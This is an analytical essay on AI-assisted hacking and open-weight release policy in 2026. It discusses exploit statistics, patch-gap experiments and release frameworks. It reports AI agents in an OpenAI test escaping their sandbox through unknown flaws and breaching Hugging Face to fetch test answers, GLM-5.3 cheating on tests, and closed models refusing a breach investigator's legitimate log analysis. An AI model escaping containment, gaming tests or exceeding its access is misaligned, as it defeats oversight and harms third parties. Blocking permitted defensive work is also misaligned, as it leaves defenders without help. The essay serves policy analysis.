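Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, and that several were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser.

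Mozilla could write and release the fixes itself. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners fixed, because by convention companies keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days while they work on it. That convention justifies withholding the details of an unfixed flaw, but publishing the total would hardly help an attacker. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed and that there was "something fishy about the data" (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

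More is known about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned separately. Coopersmith (2026) copied the company's May totals in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity (2026) checked them again in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, almost five months after the launch and around the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May | Almost five months after launch |
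|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 or 421 |

The last row has two figures because Anthropic's public list of individual flaws showed 202 fixes, while its dashboard showed 421. Depending on which is right, maintainers had fixed roughly 8% or 17% of the flaws reported to them. In May, Anthropic said the number of fixes was low partly because most reports were still within the 90-day period. For everything it had reported by then, that period had ended by 20 August, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

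Even if the higher figure is right, maintainers fixed only about 100 flaws a month over the summer. At that rate, they would need another year and a half or so to deal with the flaws already reported. Most of the suspected flaws hadn't reached maintainers, because people had to check each one first.

Some of those suspected flaws are mistakes or not very serious, so the backlog is less alarming than it looks. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 that Mythos had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. Garrity found a wider gap in the later data. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published records.

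A fix also doesn't protect users until they install it. Anthropic counts the fixes that maintainers have made to the code, but there is no public figure for how many hospitals, banks or other users had installed them by late August.

The gate therefore probably helped large companies that maintain their own code, and did much less for volunteer projects and the people who depend on them. Businesses using Anthropic's Claude Security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says this was faster largely because the businesses were repairing their own software. Opus 4.7 was also publicly available, so some of the defensive work didn't depend on early access to Mythos.

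### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in less than half the time that two estimates, taken together, would have suggested. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend for closed models in building exploits. The research group Lyptus had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported. Adding the two gives a lead of roughly a year.

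Z.ai's training method may be part of the explanation. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-weight base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai credited all the gains to further training in which the model practised tasks in artificial environments and learned from its successes and failures. It announced the result two months after releasing GLM-5.2, so a developer that already has a strong base model can apparently make it much better at hacking without the long and expensive work of training a new one.

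It is hard to predict how far a shortage of chips would lengthen the lag. Training a new base model takes enormous computing power, and developers with fewer chips have to wait longer or settle for a smaller model. Practice, in which the model attempts many tasks, also takes computing power, but how much depends heavily on how well the developer designs the tasks. Export controls would probably have more effect if the next advance requires a much larger base model than if it comes from better practice.

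Better algorithms can lengthen or shorten the lag. If a closed developer discovers a more efficient way to train and keeps it secret, its lead grows. Once the method becomes public or a rival works it out, followers can reach the same level with less computing power. Distillation also shortens the lag.

Developers' decisions also affect the lag. If other open-weight developers cut hacking data as Moonshot AI did, the lag in hacking could grow even while the general lag shrank. If a closed developer keeps a finished model to itself for six months, the measured lag gets shorter but the actual gap in ability doesn't, because researchers start counting at the announcement.

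### Why the same lag is worth less when progress speeds up

Lyptus measured progress by how long a human would need to do the hacking tasks that AI can complete. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019. If the lag stays the same while this doubling speeds up, defenders must deal with more new capabilities in the same number of months.

Suppose each doubling of model capability exposes 4,000 serious flaws that earlier models missed, defenders can fix 1,000 a month, and an API gate always gives them five months before open-weight models catch up. If capability doubles every six months, defenders finish each batch in four months, with a month to spare.

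If capability doubles every three months, a new batch of flaws arrives before defenders have finished fixing the previous one. They still fix the first two batches in time, but 1,000 flaws in the third remain when attackers using open-weight models can find them. For the fourth batch, 2,000 remain. By the sixth, all 4,000 remain, even though the gate gives defenders five months for each batch.

A longer lag would only postpone this, because the backlog would keep growing. In this example, defenders could keep up indefinitely if they fixed about 1,350 flaws a month instead of 1,000. AI could well make repairs that much faster by checking reports and writing fixes, but the backlog in open-source software suggests it hadn't done so by late summer 2026.

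New flaws won't turn up in real software in such regular batches, and there may eventually be fewer left to find. Still, the example shows why five months in 2026 may help defenders less than five months in 2024. Defenders also can't start early on flaws that only the next model can find.

### Measuring the value of a head start

Researchers could measure what the Mythos head start achieved by having GLM-5.3 attack the versions of important programs that people were using in April and in late August. The tests would run on isolated machines, with the same time and budget for each set. If GLM-5.3 built working exploits for 100 flaws in the April versions and 40 in the August versions, defenders would have removed 60% of the flaws that an attacker with GLM-5.3 could have used.

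Ordinary maintenance would have removed some of those flaws anyway, so the researchers would need to repeat the test on similar programs that Glasswing didn't cover. If exploitable flaws fell by 60% in the Glasswing programs and 20% in the others, early access probably accounted for much of the difference. The researchers would also need records of which versions people had installed, since a company still running April's version wouldn't be protected by a fix released in August.

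Anthropic or OpenAI could collect better evidence from the start with its next restricted model. If more organisations qualified than the developer could admit at once, it could choose the first group at random and admit the rest two months later. An independent body could then compare how many serious flaws and break-ins each group had after an equally capable open-weight model came out. Equal results would suggest the extra two months made little difference. If the first group did much better, developers would have a stronger case for keeping such models behind a gate and letting more defenders in early.

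## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from released weights

Early access gives some defenders a head start, but once equally capable weights are public, attackers and defenders can both use them. Which side gains more depends partly on whether defenders could have got the same help from a closed model. In July 2026, Hugging Face urgently needed such help, but the closed models it tried refused to provide it.

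### The Hugging Face breach

The attack began as an OpenAI test using ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full abilities. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's later technical report, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Many copies of both models were running as agents that could fetch software packages through an internal service. From 8 July, agents used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might host the answers to the test, and set out to get them. They found Hugging Face users' access codes already exposed online,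 and combined them with flaws in how the site processes uploaded datasets.

The agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after first running code on a Hugging Face machine. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI could have stopped them earlier, because a monitoring tool had flagged odd activity from the same test on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

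Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July. Its staff needed to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the log to leading closed models through commercial APIs. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

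The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers and used it to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen access codes and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. SaferAI had been alarmed by how readily GLM-5.2 helped with hacking tasks, but the investigators needed that readiness.

### Would trusted access have worked as well?

Hugging Face's experience shows that safeguards on closed models can block a legitimate defender responding to an attack, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It is also poor evidence that attackers gain little from open weights, because this attack didn't use any.

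Trusted access would probably have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem if the company had arranged it beforehand. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the breach and urged other defenders to apply. Hugging Face is well known and has its own security team, so it would presumably have qualified earlier. But a company that applies only after finding an intruder in its systems may have to wait for approval while the attack continues.

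A second advantage of running GLM-5.2, which trusted access can't easily match, was that the stolen access codes and the attacker's data never left Hugging Face's own systems. With a hosted model, Hugging Face would have sent all of this to a supplier. If that supplier had been OpenAI, Hugging Face would unknowingly have given the evidence to the company whose models had caused the breach. That might have helped explain the breach sooner, but few victims would choose it. A supplier can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic had to do with Fable 5 in June.

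For many other defenders, trusted access may work better than downloading a model. Hugging Face has engineers whose job is to run large models, but a hospital with two IT staff would struggle to set up GLM-5.2 during an attack and would be better off with an approved account that already works. Hugging Face advises defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own servers before an incident, which is sensible for those who can afford it. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

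GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models at building exploits. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that it did as well as leading American models when the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep tested it on investigating incidents and finding flaws. Developers might therefore be able to give defenders much of what they need by publishing models that are good at reading logs and code but poor at building attacks. It's unclear how far developers can separate these skills.

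In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries more about the people who build defences than about those who respond to emergencies. Saxe argues that stricter guardrails and release rules also hold back start-ups, independent researchers and companies outside the AI industry that could be inventing new protections. Vetting works better for established security teams than for people who have not yet started their projects.

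### When both sides search harder

Even if defenders get the same models as attackers, the balance between them can shift. A simple calculation, based on Ross Anderson's example of a program with very many rare bugs, shows that equal help can make security much worse before making it better.

A hypothetical program has 1,000,000 flaws, and each takes an average of a billion hours of searching to find. People search at random, and defenders fix whatever they find.

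1. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours finds about one flaw, because 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1.
2. After *d* hours of searching, defenders have missed a share of the flaws equal to about e^(−*d* / 1,000,000,000). If they search for 10 million hours, that is e^(−0.01), or 99%. They have fixed only 1%, so the attacker's flaw almost certainly still works.
3. Now suppose AI makes both sides 100 times as productive. The attacker finds 100 flaws. The defenders do the equivalent of a billion hours, which leaves e^(−1), or 37%, of the flaws unfixed. They don't find all of them because a random search turns up some flaws several times and misses others. The attacker holds about 37 flaws that still work.
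4. If both sides become 1,000 times as productive, the attacker finds 1,000 flaws, but the defenders miss only e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. The attacker is left with almost nothing.

| Who becomes more productive | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defenders have fixed | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1% | About 1 |
| Both, 100 times | 100 | 63% | About 37 |
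| Both, 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | About 0.05 |
| Only the defenders, 100 times | 1 | 63% | About 0.4 |
| Only the attacker, 100 times | 100 | 1% | About 99 |

The attacker does best when both sides are 100 times as productive. Beyond that, the number of usable flaws falls but stays above its starting level until both are about 650 times as productive. This is because attackers benefit from the first improvements immediately, while defenders have to get through a large part of a million flaws before their work makes much difference.

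Publishing weights is meant to let defenders gain along with attackers. Trusted access is meant to benefit only defenders, although jailbreaks and theft will give attackers some of the benefit too. Only attackers gain when they have a model without safeguards and the only model defenders have refuses to help them.

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, and both sides tend to find the easy ones first, so defenders are more likely to have already fixed what an attacker finds. With the mix of easy and hard bugs behind Anderson's equivalence result, equal gains for attackers and defenders would roughly cancel out. The steep rise and fall in the table therefore depends on all the flaws being equally hard to find. Access to the same weights also doesn't guarantee that both sides gain equally. A gang may have the money for computing and the time to use it, while the volunteer who maintains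 a free program has neither.

The table also assumes that every fix takes effect immediately, but a fix protects a computer only once somebody has installed it. Suppose a hospital's computers have nine in ten of the available fixes. In the row where both sides are 1,000 times as productive, defenders have fixed nearly all of the attacker's 1,000 flaws, but about 100 still work against the hospital, far more than the single flaw at the start. Installing fixes quickly therefore matters more as people find flaws faster.

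Slow installation is also risky because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw is. They can compare the old code with the new to work out an attack, then use it on systems that haven't been updated.

### Turning Firefox's fixes into attacks

Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into attacks. Mozilla adds these fixes to Firefox's public code before it sends the new version to users, and the time in between is called the patch gap. In the past, only skilled attackers could make much use of this gap, since turning a fix into an attack took a lot of time and expertise.

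*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated an unsophisticated hacker. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) adds details from the full report. The team gave GLM-5.3 a current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and left it to work alone. Mozilla labels such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which ones closed security holes. Its goal was to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything.

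GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. An attacker could use the same technique to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, and none refused or blocked the requests. The researchers had presented the work as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do.

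The $1,000 figure leaves out a lot of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including building a realistic test environment. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser cost them about $100,000 and failed. They warn that such attacks might still succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model.

The published fixes weren't enough for the model to attack the most recent Firefox versions. It also needed a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The experiment therefore helped defenders too, but only because the people running it chose to report the flaw.

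Closed models can do similar work. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an N-day is a flaw that already has a public fix) reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built 8 full attacks from 21 fixes to Windows, whose code isn't public. These results don't show that GLM-5.3 is better at attacking Firefox, because Anthropic counted success per fix, while GLM-5.3 could pick the most promising fix in each version. Anthropic's public models could also build some exploits, but only when the company switched off their safeguards, which Epoch AI didn't have to do with GLM-5.3.

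Ament and colleagues don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall. They advise shortening the patch gap, which software makers can do by keeping fixes private until they are ready to deliver them and by delivering them faster. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours. Hospitals and factories often run software that they can't update even monthly, so this advice would help them much less than people whose browsers update themselves.

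### The flaws of October 2026

So many serious flaws and break-ins came to light in late October that people began to talk of a "Black October". In *Is this the new cyber normal?*, the developer Silcock (2026) went through eight cases from about a week, including one in which somebody posted Linux flaws in the wrong group chat.

The most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that let an attacker remotely run commands on web servers using PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the flaws scored 9.2 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, and that news of them leaked before fixes were ready. A suspected China-linked group then used them to take full control of 25 servers and enter a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S.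 Government-Affiliated Network* (2026).

GitLab, a program that companies use to store and manage their code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 that affected versions going back 12 years (The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026)). A fix was available, but upgrading GitLab didn't protect the volunteers behind Alpine Linux, a free operating system, because the flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab runs on, and they still had the old copy of Ruby. They found this out after somebody tried to break in, and had to rebuild the server (The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026)). Ordinary companies can surely install a fix and remain exposed too, if people who build an operating system can.

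Some of the other cases involved simple flaws. Le Fil IA's *Octobre noir* (2026) reports that eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity, had protected some certificates with very simple keys, one of which was the number 4. A researcher said that Claude had broken the keys in a single request.

A wave of disclosures like this isn't necessarily bad news. GitLab's flaw was dangerous for 12 years before anyone announced it, and users are safer now that they can fix it. The month looks like the middle of the worked example, where both sides find far more flaws than before and defenders haven't yet caught up. But it would look the same if defenders were just finding and reporting more, so a few weeks of news can't show which side is ahead.

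### What investigators have traced

Investigators have linked several attacks to AI, but it's much harder to link one to a particular model.

| Case | What investigators or victims reported | What that says about open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's own models, with reduced safeguards | Attack by closed models; defence with an open-weight one |
| DIVD, a Dutch group that reports security flaws, by 1 October | An AI agent used two unknown flaws in help-desk software | An agent can run on either kind of model |
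| ConnectWise, October | Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, used an open framework for AI agents | The framework is open, but the model behind it need not be |
| PHP2Shell, October | A suspected China-linked group with AI assistance | The assistance could come from either kind |
| Firefox, September to October | GLM-5.3, in Epoch AI's experiment | Shows what attackers could do, not what they have done |

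*AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agent took full control of a system within seconds. According to Le Fil IA, Microsoft blamed Storm-0940 for the ConnectWise attack and found that the group had tried to get into Microsoft 365 accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, making about 2,900 login attempts a minute. The group sometimes gained high-level access in under three hours. The speed suggests automation, but it doesn't show whose model was used.

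The Hugging Face case shows how hard it is for a victim to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face had a detailed log and expert staff, and could tell from the agents' behaviour roughly what kind of software was directing them, but not whether the model was a jailbroken closed one or an open-weight one. The answer came on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face access codes among files that their own agents had stored online. The two companies compared their findings and saw that the same outside account appeared in both.

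If an attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, its developer has no record of how it was used. Investigators are therefore more likely to trace an attack to a closed model than to an open-weight one, even if criminals use both equally. A lack of attacks traced to the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that nobody is using it to attack.

### Lambert's prediction

In early October, Nathan Lambert used that kind of evidence to argue that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos's weights had got out in April. He also said that people who warned about open weights had made a falsifiable prediction, and that they looked likely to be wrong.

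In his post of 30 October, Lambert quotes some of the April warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have new flaws to exploit in nearly all software. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning more reasonable, and thinks the chaos has so far been confined to companies that run large digital products.

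By then he was less comfortable with the word "fine". He wrote that he should have defined it, and that it undersells the disruption for anyone who wasn't already expecting a difficult period. He described the change as an expensive, forced overhaul of how the industry makes and maintains software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had calmly predicted a new era of instability. He still largely stood by his earlier post but was nervous about it. He wrote that he isn't a security expert, and that he sees only "a fine line" between technology companies having to work extra hard on security and public infrastructure going down.

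Some critics told Lambert that the people he was arguing with had never predicted a true disaster. He replied that what matters is how the public and the government heard them. That is a fair point about politics, but it doesn't help test the prediction, because two people could judge the same October differently, one calling the fallout "severe" and the other calling things "more or less fine".

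Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic take the opposite view of GLM-5.3. They concluded in September that its weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking abilities available to malicious people, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. Epoch AI's experiment supports their claim, which is about what attackers are able to do, while Lambert's early-October claim was about harm that people could already see. Both can be right for a while, since attacks take time to plan and victims take more time to notice them.

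The experiment also weakens part of Lambert's earlier reasoning. In his April Interconnects post on Mythos, he guessed that a model of its size would need about 100 high-end chips costing $10,000 a day, which would stop most people who could download it from running it. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, and attacking a Firefox version with it cost about $1,000. Lambert answers that a criminal who finds the exploit still has to get people to visit the web page. But criminals have been tricking people into opening links for decades, so that step probably won't stop many of them.

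Lambert says his underlying view was that open models balance attack and defence, which may be right in the long run. In the worked example, though, perfectly balanced gains initially took the attacker from one usable flaw to 37. In reality, defenders had already had Glasswing's head start by October, and a leak in April would have taken it away.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* supports Lambert's position with an argument that doesn't depend on how October turned out. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond, so people have to prepare before they see evidence. Criminals who hack with open weights would do billions of dollars of damage, but the damage would be visible and society could react. The weakness in this argument is that society couldn't withdraw the weights, only repair software faster and decide differently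 about the next release.

Defenders also have more to lose than attackers from an unreliable model. In *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that the security company Irregular caught GLM-5.3 breaking its instructions during tests. A bank that lets such a model operate freely on its own network has to worry about what the model might damage, a concern that a gang using it to attack the bank mostly doesn't share.

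### Finding out which models attackers use

On their podcast, Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked what would change their minds (Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*). Better records of real attacks ought to. Investigators should start from a random sample of serious break-ins, because lists compiled by AI developers leave out nearly everything that people do with downloaded models. For each break-in, they would try to record:

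- which model the attacker used, and whether it ran on the attacker's own machines, through a hosting company or through the developer's API
- whether anybody had altered its safeguards
- whether the attack used an unknown flaw or one with a published fix, and how old the fix was
- whether the attacker had first tried a closed model and met a refusal

Victims' logs rarely show which models an attacker used, but seized computers often would. The Addis Ababa hacker's files showed which models were used and how often those models refused requests. Companies that host open-weight models could also keep records for a limited time and search them when police have the date and details of an attack. Such records would raise privacy concerns and would miss attackers who run the model themselves.

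Even a complete count of attacks by model would not show how many depended on open weights, because some attackers might have managed just as well with a closed model. Researchers could test this by sending the attackers' recorded requests to the closed models available at the time, with their safeguards on, and running the attacks against simulated targets. If 60 attacks used open weights and the closed models would have succeeded in 45 of them, only 15 depended on open weights.

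Researchers would also need to count the cases where defenders used an open-weight model, after a closed one had refused, to stop or clean up a break-in or to fix a flaw. Hugging Face would be one such case. If there were hundreds of them for every 15 attacks that depended on open weights, Lambert's idea of balance would look right. If they were rare, and most defenders could have got the same help through trusted access, the argument for publishing the weights of models this good at hacking would be much weaker.

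## How the answer changes as capabilities rise

People had called the release of a model dangerous before GLM-5.3. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several fairly convincing paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and false identities, so at first it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two recent graduates of Brown University had built and published their own copy, in August, with roughly $50,000 worth of computing.

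Most people in the field now consider OpenAI's 2019 alarm about GPT-2 premature, and critics of Anthropic often note that Dario Amodei was one of the GPT-2 paper's authors. The episode is a good reason to distrust untested warnings. Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and worried experts raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 50% of the harmless ones. A model they warn about has only a 9% chance of being dangerous. If they instead rely on a test that flags 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones, the chance rises to 32%. OpenAI based its 2019 warning mostly on samples of text and guesses about how people might use them. The warnings about Mythos and GLM-5.3 included counts of working exploits, which makes them harder to dismiss.

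GPT-2's release can't show whether later models are safe to publish. It did little harm because the model wasn't good at anything very dangerous, and some models now are. It is also poor evidence about whether staged release works, since there was hardly any harm for the stages to prevent. The copy of GPT-2 made at Brown is more instructive because it shows how quickly outsiders with a modest budget could make OpenAI's caution irrelevant by reproducing the model.

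### Why biology differs from hacking

The danger of releasing a model depends on what it is good at as well as how good it is. Developers test most for hacking and biological weapons, two dangers that differ in almost every way that matters when deciding whether to release the weights.

| | Hacking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Does the model add ability?** | Yes. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each | Unclear. Models know a great deal, but novices still struggle in the laboratory |
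| **Can people repair the harm?** | Mostly. They can fix the flaw and often restore the data | Often not. No update protects people from a new virus, and many victims may die |
| **How fast?** | Hours to write some fixes, weeks or years to install them everywhere | Under 11 months from the virus's genome to the first authorised Covid-19 vaccine in the West, which was a record |
| **Who bears it?** | Mainly the organisations attacked and the people who rely on them | Potentially everyone, including people in countries that had no say in the release |

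Amodei's warning about viruses rests on this difference in speed. A model might help a scientist design a vaccine as quickly as it helps somebody else alter a virus, but AI can do little to shorten the time it takes to test the vaccine on people and make billions of doses. Giving both sides the same model therefore helps the attacker more.

The more harm a model could do, the surer a developer should be that it is safe before publishing its weights. In the earlier hypothetical example, publishing was the better choice only if the model had less than about a 5% chance of being dangerous. If a biological attack could do 100 times as much harm, that limit would fall to about 0.06%. Gating probably also has a smaller downside in biology, because far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than with software flaws.

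Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and downloading a model's weights provides none of these. The risk of releasing the weights therefore depends heavily on how far the model can make up for missing skill.

### What models add in biology

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that between June and August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed that their models' biological expertise frequently exceeded that of human experts. Open-weight models tend to catch up with closed models within months, and SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2 suggest that they have done so in biology.

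In OpenAI's worst-case test, even the altered gpt-oss did worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. But the test measured written answers, and people can give good answers about laboratory work without being able to do it.

The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that resembled steps in producing a virus. Half could use leading AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, though the AI group did somewhat better at most individual tasks. The researchers' combined estimate was that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely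 to more than twice as likely.

An open-weight model as good as the ones in the trial would therefore probably not have turned many novices into competent virologists. But the trial used closed models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial also can't show how much trained biologists, the people most likely to succeed, would gain. Repeating it using a current open-weight model, with its refusals removed and the tasks kept harmless, would be much more informative than another multiple-choice test.

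Language models are also only part of the problem, and a strict rule for chatbots would not cover specialised AI tools for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that just 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards, and many of them are free to download.

### Four rules for release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues against treating model release as a choice between only open and closed. Several intermediate rules are possible, and most developers of powerful models already follow one.

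A developer can set capability thresholds by deciding in advance how it will respond to particular test results. Large companies' safety policies mostly work this way, as Zhang explains. Past one threshold, a company might restrict a model to verified users, and past a higher one, it might not release the model publicly.

Whether a model crosses a capability threshold depends heavily on the choice of test. According to Z.ai's model card, the score for finding known flaws made a seemingly modest rise from 77.2% with GLM-5.2 to 84.5% with GLM-5.3, while the number of attack-development tasks completed in six hours rose from 39 to 130. A threshold based on finding flaws could easily have missed the increase in attack development that worried people. Z.ai also wrote that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected, so a developer can cross a threshold without meaning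 to.

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is stronger evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic admitted that it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A company with this uncertainty can monitor how people use its model through an API and tighten the filters, but if it publishes the weights, it can't do either for copies that people run themselves.

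**Release only behind better gated models.** A developer could publish weights only once clearly stronger models are available through APIs, as Lambert prefers. GLM-5.3 would have met this condition, since Claude Mythos 5 was well ahead of it at building exploits. Defenders with trusted access keep an advantage, and the marginal risk is lower because attackers may already be able to jailbreak something better. But each new closed model permits a more capable open one, whether or not defenders have fixed the flaws that the last one exposed. The rule would work better if it also required defenders to have had the stronger model for a set time and to have fixed a set share of the flaws it found. The rule offers little protection in biology, because a better model doesn't shorten vaccine trials much.

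Developers could permanently limit their most dangerous models to registered users, an approach known as trusted access. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits, and neither company has promised to publish the weights later. In hacking, permanent restriction excludes many volunteers and start-ups, and it loses much of its value once another developer publishes an equally capable model. It suits dangerous biology better, because few people need such help, most of them work for institutions that can vouch for them, and society would need years to prepare for wide access.

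**Delay with vetted testers.** This is what Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and it is the rule with the most detailed public record.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled settings. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used or changed the model once the weights were out, according to Axios. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, eWeek reported. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, 11 days after the announcement, according to the technology site Noze.

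Even a short delay between launching a model and publishing its weights lets outsiders test it before publication makes the decision irreversible. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and set a deadline of 27 July for publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI had a preliminary assessment ready within that period, so a bad result could still have changed the developer's mind. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after that model's weights came out, when a bad result could only have warned others.

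Two weeks is much too short to give defenders a useful head start. In the earlier example of 1,000 flaws, even the faster defenders would have about 950 left to fix after two weeks. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. Giving maintainers the usual 90 days from then to fix them would have delayed the release until mid-November.

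The delay didn't make the safeguards last either, since altered versions appeared within days of the release. It also didn't cover the whole model family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, before those of the main model. The smaller model may be much worse at hacking, but a consistent policy would require testing both.

Z.ai also set the length of the delay before anyone had finished testing. The model card lists the model's hacking scores but gives no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found or what finding would have stopped the release. By the time the card showed 410,074 downloads in a month, it was too late for the findings or the criteria for stopping the release to make much difference. Z.ai still did more than many developers of open-weight models, but a longer delay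 with published criteria would be a clear improvement.

### A framework for open-weight releases

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai set out such criteria in general terms. Under their framework, which sorts models into three zones, developers can publish a green model's weights in full, should stage or restrict the release of a yellow model, and should not release a red model until it has been reassessed.

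To place a model, developers judge four things together:

- where and how people will run it
- who might misuse it, from ordinary users to well-funded teams
- what it could do after a skilled attacker had altered it
- how well society could withstand the harm

The same model can therefore be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next, if hospitals and software companies have strengthened their defences. Tse and colleagues also want open-weight models to count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. One reason is that a professional team can strip out the safeguards and share the result, which an amateur can then use without special skill.

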